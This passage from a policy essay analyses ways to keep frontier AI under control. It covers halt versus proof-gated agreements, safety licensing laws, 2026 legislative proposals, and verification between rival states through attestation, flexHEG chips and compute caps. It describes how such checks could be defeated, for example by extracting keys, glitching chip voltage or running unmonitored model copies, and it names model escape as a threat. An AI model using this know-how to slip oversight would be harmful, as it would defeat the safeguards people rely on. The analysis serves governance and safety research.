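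| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Halt, no income | Gate earning 5% | Gate earning 16.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 25% | 5.3 years | 5.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 13.1 years | 14.2 years | 17.4 years |
| 80% | 31 years | 35 years | 62 years |

At the thesis's 50 per cent risk, the income from a gate adds one to four years to how long players would keep the agreement. Players who would keep to a gate for 13 years would also keep to a halt of that length. How long they keep either agreement depends much more on how dangerous they believe AI is than on the income, except when the risk is very high. Both agreements can last if it is common knowledge that alignment is hard, but neither lasts four years if the players think the risk is 15 per cent.

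The income makes an agreement easier to reach. Each player has to be 70 per cent sure that the other will keep to a ten-year halt, compared with 57 per cent for a gate that earns 16.9 per cent. But a slow gate soon loses this advantage. To be worth as much as a ten-year halt, a 15-year gate would have to earn a quarter of what unconstrained AI could.

Companies have less patience than the thesis assumes. If investors expect 15 per cent a year, a halt lasts just under five years and the gate with the higher income lasts six and a half. The model does not include salaries, so having some income may matter more to a company than it does in these figures. But a real halt on larger models would still leave companies some income, because they could keep selling the models they already have.

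The better argument for the gate is that it gives a reason to expect AI to be safe when the restrictions end, which the model simply assumes. In Dalrymple's plan, people would use verified AI during those years to strengthen the world's defences. Under a halt, they would need some other way to make AI safer. If the players stop for ten years, learn nothing and then race at the same 50 per cent risk, the delay only reduces the value of racing, measured today, from 0.28 to 0.16. For the halt to beat racing at once, research during those ten years would have to bring the risk below 16 per cent. With a three-year halt, it would only have to bring the risk below 42 per cent.

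The gate's weakness is that the dangerous models exist while it is in force. Dalrymple's workflow may start from a strongly superhuman model. A developer that breaks a halt still has to train a better model, which takes time and large data centres that others may notice, while one that breaks an agreement on gatekeepers may only have to run a model it already has without the checker. Rivals would get less warning, and Fudenberg and Koh found that at moderate levels of danger firms can keep to a safe pace only if they notice cheating quickly. An agreement on gates therefore needs closer inspection than an agreement to halt, even though developers give up less under it.

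Developers could also halt first and then work behind the gate. World models and specifications are now the slow part of the work, and a halt would give people time to write and audit them. In Dalrymple's game, a one-year halt followed by ten years behind a gate that yields 16.9 per cent keeps 63 per cent of AI's value, above the 51 per cent that cooperation requires. The halt could last about five years before either player had a reason to break the agreement.

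## Licensing laws that would require proof of safety

A government can require developers to use the gatekeeper even if they would rather race. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggested a law that puts the burden of proof on developers. Above some threshold of capability or risk, a company would have to show that its system is safe before using it.

### How the licence would work

Such a law needs a threshold because no regulator can examine every chatbot. The easiest thing to measure is the computation that goes into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. A threshold could also depend on what the model can do, which is more directly related to the danger but harder to measure.

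The government then sets the bound, for example a 0.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the acute risk period. This is a political decision about how much danger the public should accept. The developer submits a world model, a specification and a proof certificate. The regulator can run the proof checker itself, but its engineers must audit the world model and the specification by hand. If they are satisfied, the regulator permits a particular use for a limited time, and it withdraws the permission if the world model turns out to be wrong.

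In the toy electricity grid, the regulator would suspend the controller's licence if it learned that an attacker could cause larger frequency shifts than the proof assumed. The suspension would last until the operator installed the bigger battery and submitted a new proof.

Companies that choose and pay their own inspectors tend to look for lenient ones. Proof certificates remove part of this problem, since the checker returns the same result no matter who pays for the check. An auditor could still be lenient about the world model, so the regulator would have to license the auditors or do the audit itself.

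### The number that aviation regulators use

Airliners already need this kind of permission, since regulators must certify each new design. In both the United States and Europe, the regulators' guidance limits the average probability of each catastrophic system failure to about one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators derived the limit from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once every million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one every ten million hours. The regulators assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

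No manufacturer could show by test flights that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. For 95 per cent confidence, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without the failure. Engineers calculate the probability instead. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of catastrophe in any given hour is one in ten billion.

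Dalrymple's 0.6 per cent, spread over ten years, is about 7 in 100 million per hour. This is slightly stricter than the limit regulators set for all of an airliner's catastrophic system failures combined, which is one in ten million per hour. But an air crash kills the people on one aircraft, and a regulator would presumably want a much lower limit for a catastrophe that could kill everyone.

The precedent is weaker for software, which an AI licence would mostly cover. Aviation regulators require a disciplined development process, which is stricter for more critical software, but they do not assign a probability to programming errors. Since 2011, an industry standard has let manufacturers use formal mathematical proofs in place of some software tests, though regulators do not require such proofs.

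A certificate is also only as reliable as its assumptions. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if an automatic system wrongly pushed the nose down. In 2018 and 2019, two crews were unable to recover, and 346 people died. Regulators worldwide then grounded the aircraft. An AI regulator would need to detect such a false assumption from monitoring data before an accident.

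### Aguirre's five tiers

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a licensing scheme that would require a quantitative guarantee for the most dangerous systems it allows. Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it.

His risk tiers depend on three properties. An AI has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or consequential actions without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it can do many things that nobody specifically trained it for, as GPT-4 could. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes.

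| Tier | Which AI | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve wherever people can use the model |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority that has jurisdiction over the developer | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm below authorised levels, plus independent audits, including attacks on the model with and without access to its internals; national authorities approve these wherever people can use the model |
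| RT-3 | Strong in all three | That national authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels, plus required specifications, including cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Also above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

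The AI agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days would probably fall in RT-3 or higher, so the strictest licence would apply to systems that already exist. One required specification, alignment with human values, has no accepted mathematical definition.

Aguirre calls for quantitative guarantees before development of the most powerful systems in his main text, but in his table he requires only an approved plan before training and the guarantee before deployment. The table's rule is more realistic for mainstream AI, because nobody can prove how a model will behave before its weights exist. A gatekeeper would make the stricter rule easier to meet, because a developer could prove in advance that the surrounding software blocks any action without a certificate, however the model turns out.

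The caps on computation are a backstop. By Aguirre's rough figures, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach the operating limit, and at full speed they would reach the training limit in less than four months. As methods improve, more capable models will fit under the training limit. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in five years, the level at which his scheme starts to require reports. An international agency could lower the cap in response.

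A company could not avoid the licensing rules by training a small model on a large one's answers, because Aguirre would count the large model's computation toward the small model's total. He also allows no exemption for open-weight models, and wants regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

Licensing takes time to set up, so Aguirre would change liability law first. By his count, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to effect. Developers of AI that is strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had not been negligent. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was provably safe, or by producing a risk analysis in which the expected harm was negligible. The risk analysis is a much easier test, so if a licence also accepted it, most developers would choose it, and the law would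 no longer require proof.

### What the laws and bills of late 2026 require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is the model for much American legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that it leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

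SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state. They do not need permission to train, use or release a model.

The law does give a voluntary gatekeeper some legal force, because large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promised that no model would act without a proof, California could fine the company for breaking that promise. That might reassure rivals a little. But the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the strictest duties begin.

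In Congress, the main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in July 2026. The duties it would place on developers depend on their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The bill would license the evaluators who assess the companies, but it would not require developers to have a licence to release a model. Congress has been slow with AI legislation in general. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

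Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which leaked in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model. Independent evaluators could take payment from the companies they assess, provided it did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

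Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording that overrides state laws.

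Anthropic's draft reverses the burden of proof that Dalrymple and colleagues wanted. Suppose the evidence about a new model is so poor that experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe anywhere between 0.1 and 20 per cent. Under a licence that caps this risk at 0.6 per cent, the model stays unused because the developer cannot show that the risk is low enough. Anthropic's draft would let the developer release the model, because the government cannot show that a catastrophe is imminent. The burden of proof decides the outcome when evidence is poor, which it will be if alignment is hard and failures stay hidden until AI is powerful.

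Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) proposes something closer to a licence than the American bills do. It recommends filling ten gaps. The missing measures include defined risk thresholds, independent verification, proof of safety before release, controls on internal use and a power to halt deployment. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. A licensing law would need that decision to set its bound on risk. The report's summary does not specify that the proof of safety must be mathematical. The government does not have to follow the committee's advice.

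The EU's AI Act requires a check before a company sells a high-risk AI system or puts it into service, but for many systems the company does the check itself. High-risk systems include AI that helps keep electricity supplies safe, so the toy grid controller would probably count as one. The developer has to reduce risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the Act sets no numerical limit. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce risks, but do not need permission to release the models.

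| Law or proposal | Permission before use? | Internal use? | Quantitative proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | California requires risk assessments and summaries | Not required; a company may choose it |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No, but independent audits | Weaker than Anthropic's draft on containment and automated AI research | Not required |
| Anthropic's draft | No; the government has to win in court | Provisions on containment failures and automated AI research | Not required |
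| *Guardrails for growth* (advice) | Calls for safety evidence before release and a power to halt | Calls for controls on use, training and containment | Calls for risk thresholds, but does not specify mathematical proof |
| EU AI Act | A check before use for high-risk systems, often by the company itself | Covers a grid operator's own controller, but mostly not a developer's unreleased general model | Not required |
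| Aguirre's scheme (proposal) | Yes, for AI strong in two or three properties | Approval of a plan before training for RT-3 | A bounded risk for RT-2, a guaranteed bound for RT-3 |

A developer could include a proof in its evidence under any of these laws, but would gain little, because a competitor could satisfy the same law with tests. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since premature rules may entrench ineffective methods. Incident reports could be useful for licensing too, because regulators could learn from them where world models have gone wrong.

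### Whether a proof requirement is a ban

No developer can yet prove a useful bound on the risk from a general model that acts throughout the economy. A law that required such a proof now would ban these models until someone could provide one. Aguirre accepts this, and he expects strict liability to stop companies from building fully general AI until they can make it controllable. He thinks people could get nearly everything they want from narrower or less autonomous tools.

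A developer could end its exclusion under such a ban by producing a proof, without the new political decision needed to lift an ordinary ban. That gives companies a reason to fund better world models and specifications. The difference may also matter politically. In September 2026, the British government refused to support a bill against superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

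The incentive works only if companies believe a proof is possible. If they don't, they will spend their money on weakening the law, most easily by loosening the definition of "guarantee". A government could reduce this pressure by requiring proofs first for narrow uses such as power grids and medical devices, where engineers know how to write the specifications. Meanwhile, it could require general models to run behind software that provably controls their access to networks and money. Proving that the software controls this access is a much smaller claim than proving that the models will never cause a catastrophe.

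AEI makes the related argument that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules, and it prefers mandatory transparency. This is a good reason not to write a list of tests into law, but a weaker one against a numerical bound, which leaves the developer free to choose the method. The specifications would still need updating, and under Anthropic's draft only Congress could update them.

### Whether licences favour incumbents

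A proof requirement is easier for a rich company to meet. In the earlier invented example, a specification and proof tools cost £100 million. That is 1 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns £10 billion a year, and two years' revenue for a start-up that earns £50 million. This gives people reason to be suspicious when large companies ask for rules. OpenAI, for example, supports the outside safety reviews in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

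However, large companies do not generally behave as if strict rules would help them. Aguirre observes that they claim to favour reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose particular proposals, and that most AI companies publicly or privately resisted SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. A public body could also pay for the tools and publish the specifications it has approved, so that newcomers could reuse them. A valid certificate from a small company counts as much as one from a large company, whereas licences that depend on an official's judgement favour applicants with good lawyers and a familiar name.

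Laws usually protect small companies by exempting them, and the FRONTIER Act partly does this by matching its duties to the developer's size. But a small company with very little revenue can have a dangerous system if it adapts a powerful open-weight model. Aguirre's tiers would cover that system because they depend on what it can do and count the original model's computation. His proposal would therefore protect fewer newcomers than the bill does, and it is hard to see how a law meant to prevent catastrophes could avoid this.

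### How far one country's law reaches

A country with a large market can make foreign companies follow its rules. For example, a foreign developer that earns £2 billion a year in the European Union would rather comply than leave if a gatekeeper would cost it £1 billion a year. The company may as well use the gatekeeper everywhere if most of the cost is in designing it, but if most of the cost is lost performance, it will sell the verified version in Europe and a faster one elsewhere.

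Countries regulate aviation partly by controlling market access. China was able to ground the American-made 737 MAX two days before the United States did because each country decides what may fly in its airspace. Aguirre's scheme applies the same principle by requiring approval from authorities wherever people can use a model.

This power covers sales and use in the country. It does not stop a foreign company from running an unreleased model in its own laboratory, or a foreign government from running one in secret, and it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Aguirre points out that the EU's AI Act exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American companies and could prevent the deployment of superintelligence in Europe but not its development elsewhere. Britain is in an even weaker position, because most of the advanced models come from companies headquartered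 in the United States and China, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges.

Suppose that six of the ten developers in the earlier example are American and a licensing law binds all six, while the other four carry on without a gatekeeper. In the intermediate case, where alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, the total risk of catastrophe falls from 83 to 68 per cent. Almost all of this reduction comes from the possibility that alignment is easy, because if it is hard, four unverified developers are still nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

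National laws help much more if a few governments pass them together. On Dalrymple's figures, ten developers who decide independently must each be about 94 per cent sure that each of the others will show restraint for restraint to be worthwhile. If two governments can bind all ten, each needs to be only 57 per cent sure of the other. China already makes companies register generative AI services with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. The checks mostly concern forbidden content, but the country has a system for refusing permission.

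A government that acts alone still gets the worst payoff in Dalrymple's game, 0.08. It can avoid this by passing a law that takes effect only when its rival's law does. If the rival refuses, both go on racing as before. With a 15 per cent accident risk, mutual racing is worth 0.47 to each and mutual safety 0.66, so both governments should pass the law, even though the ordinary game at that risk is a prisoner's dilemma. This assumes that the winner shares generously. If the loser gets only a tenth as much as the winner, both prefer the laws only when the accident risk is above 34 per cent.

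Aguirre's plan contains a version of this offer, in which the United States would pause the largest training runs, invite other countries to do the same, and warn that it might resume if they refused. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a global convention on AI safety, where governments could negotiate laws that take effect at the same time. Each government would then need to know whether the others were enforcing the law on their own developers, including military laboratories that foreign inspectors have never entered.

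## Proof certificates and chips as checks between rivals

Proof certificates might let governments check whether their rivals are enforcing matching laws. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this would take very little mutual trust, because every party can read the specification and run the checker. They point out that low-trust checks also helped governments ratify several nuclear treaties. If the comparison holds, formal methods could help create the coordination that, according to the objection, they require.

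### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

An agreement can survive imperfect inspections. In Dalrymple's two-player game, suppose mainstream AI has a 15 per cent accident risk. Each player's payoff is 0.66 if both keep to safe design. A player who secretly races gets 0.84, but if inspectors catch it early, its rival races too and each gets 0.47. A player therefore gains from secretly racing only if the chance of early detection is below about 49 per cent.

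| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Payoff from undetected cheating | Payoff if both end up racing | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.55 | 75% |
| 15% | 0.84 | 0.47 | 49% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 27% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.28 | None |

Inspection can therefore keep players in the agreement even if they think AI is harmless, as long as inspectors catch three cheats in four. As with matching laws, this assumes that the eventual winner shares generously. Otherwise, at a 15 per cent risk, both players would rather race than keep the agreement, and there would be no agreement for inspectors to enforce.

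Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result with a different model in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They find that an agreement is stable if a cheat would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning before its rivals reacted, if the parties put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10 per cent or more, and if winning is less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power. These numbers fit a simple calculation: if the present balance is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, a cheat expects 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is no real gain.

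### From one state's laboratory to another's inspector

Suppose a laboratory in country A runs a powerful model behind a gatekeeper, and country B sends an inspector to confirm it.

The two governments first have to agree on what the gatekeeper must guarantee. They might start with a software guarantee that no command from the model leaves the data centre until the checker has accepted a proof. They might also want to limit the risk from the commands that do leave, which requires a world model. B will ask what A's world model omits. A will hesitate to share an accurate model of its power grid or military networks, because an enemy could use it to find weaknesses. In ARIA's revised thesis, Ammann calls for research on bargaining methods for parties who reveal only part of their attitudes to risk. Such methods could help the governments agree on an acceptable level of risk, but they could not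 give B the facts that A withholds.

A's laboratory then looks for a proof. B doesn't need to supervise the search, because a failed search produces no certificate. The danger is that a proof may be valid but prove the wrong statement. If the specification defines "leaving the data centre" as passing through a network cable, an engineer can walk out with a memory stick without violating it.

Checking the proof requires less trust than any other step, because B needs only a file from A and a program that B's own engineers can write. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. A bug could still let a false proof through, so B might have two teams write separate checkers and run both on its own computers.

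But B cannot tell from the file whether A's data centre is running the program it describes. Checking this is the hardest part of the process, and Ammann treats it as an open problem. She writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it", and B will not act on a proof about some other system.

Attestation is a partial solution. The certificate includes a hash of the proved program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program at all. A chip in A's data centre computes the hash of the software it has loaded. It then signs that hash, along with a random number B has just sent, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents A from replaying an old answer. If the two hashes match and the signature is genuine, B has evidence that the proved program is running on that chip.

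A could defeat this by extracting the key, which would let it sign anything. It could also alter the chip's start-up software and disturb the voltage just as the chip checks whether that software is genuine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes disturbing the voltage as the most common physical attack on such checks. The easiest way to cheat is to leave the inspected machine as it is and run a copy of the model on computers that B has never seen.

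A also has secrets to protect, above all the model's weights. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, or it could let trusted hardware examine the model and report only the result. Developers have built a prototype in which an evaluator tests a model without seeing its weights and the developer never sees the test questions. Petrie and colleagues describe a less technical method, in which B's representative studies detailed logs in a controlled room and takes away only what they can remember. An AI agent might one day do this job and report only its conclusion, but both countries would have to trust the agent.

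The biggest weakness in the comparison with nuclear treaties is that anyone with access to a model's weights can quickly copy them. Uranium cannot be duplicated, so inspectors who account for all of it know that none has gone elsewhere. Computing power is more like uranium, because AI chips are expensive physical objects that few factories can make. Most proposals for checks between rivals therefore concentrate on chips.

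### Chips that run only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the gatekeeper into provably compliant hardware, which would run a program only if the program came with a proof that it met the hardware's specification. Breaking the rules would be physically impossible, so nobody would have to rely on courts to punish violations.

They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to make and spread a virus. Data-centre chips would not run an AI without a safety proof, DNA synthesisers would not make the virus's sequence, and drones would not fly. Each machine would be an independent obstacle. Chips could also stop working after a set date or outside a permitted area. Chips of another design would need a steady supply of digital tokens, so a regulator could shut down an AI project by stopping the supply.

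Such hardware would reduce the number of parties that have to cooperate. AI developers could not opt out, because they could not buy a powerful chip that ran unproved code. But every manufacturer of powerful chips would have to build in the restriction, and governments would have to stop anyone from making chips without it, so the proposal calls for a global industry standard. The plan would still depend on agreement, though agreement among a few chipmakers may be easier to reach than agreement among all AI developers.

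The proposal also requires a different kind of AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so they want other AI systems to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They concede that a system might need human-level general intelligence to do this for itself, and by then it could be too late. Until someone does this translation, their chips would not run today's leading models.

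Their case for proof rests partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that if no proof exists that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This argument applies only to the computer as the theory describes it. They cite an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction slowly charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A valid proof about the chip's logical design would miss this attack because the design doesn't include the capacitor's charge.

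They present many of the missing pieces as challenges for other researchers. Nobody had a general method for proving claims about physical hardware, a formal model of every possible way to tamper with a device, or sensors with proven accuracy. They also warn that an enemy could easily disable a chip that destroys itself when it detects tampering.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more developed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), comes from three reports that ARIA commissioned in 2025. Dalrymple devised the original concept, and he and Ammann co-wrote the overview with Petrie and others.

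In this design, a sealed enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a small computer called the guarantee processor. The processor can read the data going in and out of the chip, and it encrypts and signs what leaves. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It can also blow thousands of microscopic fuses to make the chip useless. The processor's design would be open source so rivals could look for back doors.

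The processor can do no more than help the owner prove claims about what the chip has done, or it can enforce rules and block forbidden work. The power to change those rules could belong to the owner, a government or a group of states that must all sign each change. A chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working.

The processors could help the gatekeeper in several ways. They could add up how much computation went into a model and certify only that the total was below a limit. They could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers a trusted computer nearby, since signals take time to travel, though usually only precisely enough to identify the country. They could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run it, and only with its safeguards in place. This would keep models trained on such chips under the gatekeeper's control even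 if someone stole or published their weights, but it would not affect weights that are already public.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on the attacker. A covert attacker wants to cheat without anyone noticing, so seals and cameras that reveal tampering may be enough. An overt attacker is willing to break the agreement openly and take over its own chips, so the enclosure has to disable the chips before anyone can remove the controls.

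Petrie and Aarne found four commercial devices with the highest rating under the main security standard for such enclosures, and no public record of anyone breaking them. They still think nation states can probably break the best enclosures available today. The cost per device is unknown. If it were £100,000, a government could break the enclosures of 1,000 chips for £100 million. AI chips are also harder to seal than the small security devices that hold these ratings, because one chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure to remove it.

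| How to add the guarantee | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on existing chips | Fastest | Records what the chip did but cannot stop the owner from running other software |
| Firmware update | 2–4 years for a full version if integration is easy | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and voltage attacks can defeat it |
| Extra component on existing chips | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Easier to separate from the chip |
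| Built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years to displace unmodified chips at the frontier | Needs the manufacturer's help, and outsiders find it harder to audit |

The estimate for new chips allows one to four years to change the designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful in frontier development. If manufacturers started work now, the changeover would finish between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data centres. They put the cost of a working version at $10 million to $100 million. That is small next to the cost of those data centres, but installing it would require cooperation from chipmakers or data-centre operators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 study of how to pause AI, still calls flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". It recommends working in parallel on simpler controls,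 such as chips that need their licence renewed periodically or can communicate only with a fixed set of other chips.

Running the encryption seems to add modest overhead. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between H100 chips would take about 3 per cent of their computing power. Encrypting the traffic to each chip's main memory as well would take about 11 per cent. They guess that developers would tolerate an overhead of 1 to 2 per cent in normal circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with strong political support.

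Dalrymple originally imagined a bug-free, tamper-proof device that would enforce agreed rules without revealing its owner or location to any authority. He and his co-authors now consider key parts of that vision infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip that searches software for weaknesses cannot detect whether its user intends to repair or exploit them. Many safety properties still lack a definition precise enough for a chip to check them. Early devices would also need occasional physical inspections, so someone would have to keep a register of owners and locations.

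FlexHEGs therefore depend on some of the trust they are supposed to replace. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third report, begins with the non-technical conditions for trusting the devices at all. Each device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the output that most of them agree on. The United States and China could each supply one, but they would have to agree on who made the third.

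### A treaty that caps training

Checks on chips could also enforce a simpler rule than one requiring a proof of safety, such as a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China impose such a limit. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with current methods.

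MIRI's proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. This strict limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could continue to use existing models, which are now much more capable than those that existed when MIRI published the proposal.

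To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing chips through company records, intelligence agencies, electricity use and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether the owners were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later automate some of this work.

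The limit of 16 chips fits the training thresholds reasonably well. At Aguirre's rough figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100, 16 chips at full speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A small unmonitored group of chips could do some training that should have had approval, but would need a long time to do anything the agreement bans.

Large data centres are harder to check, because a banned training run would be a small part of their work. Petrie and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which resembles how nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Each guarantee processor issues a signed receipt for its chip's work and idle time. The operator then shows that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity and that none of the work contributed to a banned model.

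The inspectors' accounts have to be very accurate. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, so 4 per cent of its capacity would be enough to reach the limit of 10²⁴. With 100,000 chips, 0.4 per cent would be enough. Operators might also disguise the results of earlier computation as ordinary training data, though Petrie and colleagues think researchers can probably solve this problem.

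Better algorithms would undermine the cap even if the accounting were perfect. At the rate of improvement Aguirre cites, someone with 16 chips could, five years from now, train a model in a week that would take 10²⁴ FLOP today, without needing anyone's permission. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. Counting operations on chips would not reveal a researcher working out a new algorithm on a whiteboard, so this part of the agreement would depend on laws, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

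### Why Washington and Beijing resist

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not exist. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, says the United States has no incentive to let an international agreement constrain the leading AI companies, because most of them are American and it can regulate them itself. It says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

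Certificates and guarantee processors partly meet China's objection, because they could confirm a claim without revealing the weights. MIRI's plan would begin with inspectors in the data centres, which is much closer to what China refuses. Before FlexHEGs could replace those inspectors, they would have to be in widespread use, and China would have to be satisfied that American chips contained no hidden controls. Petrie and colleagues suggest that experts from each side could review the other's designs and take sample chips apart to confirm that they match, though some chipmakers would regard those designs as secrets too.

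The American objection is harder to meet with technology. Petrie and colleagues assume that governments hold back from cooperating because they lack credible assurance that their competitors will show restraint. If so, better checks would solve the problem. Chatham House's account implies that Washington would hold back even with perfect checks, because it expects to gain more from competing. Washington would then resemble a player in Dalrymple's game who thinks the accident risk is low or does not expect a rival to share.

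Despite the deadlock, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, though talks are a long way from inspections. Chatham House thinks that substantial cooperation may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes politically worse than coordinating. That would be late to start designing chips, since new hardware could take until the 2030s to spread. This is a good reason to fund the research now, even for someone who doubts that governments will soon agree to use it.

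### Which chips a check would reach

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments might be able to track them. A guarantee built into Nvidia's chips would cover much of the world's frontier AI, but China is building a separate supply. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

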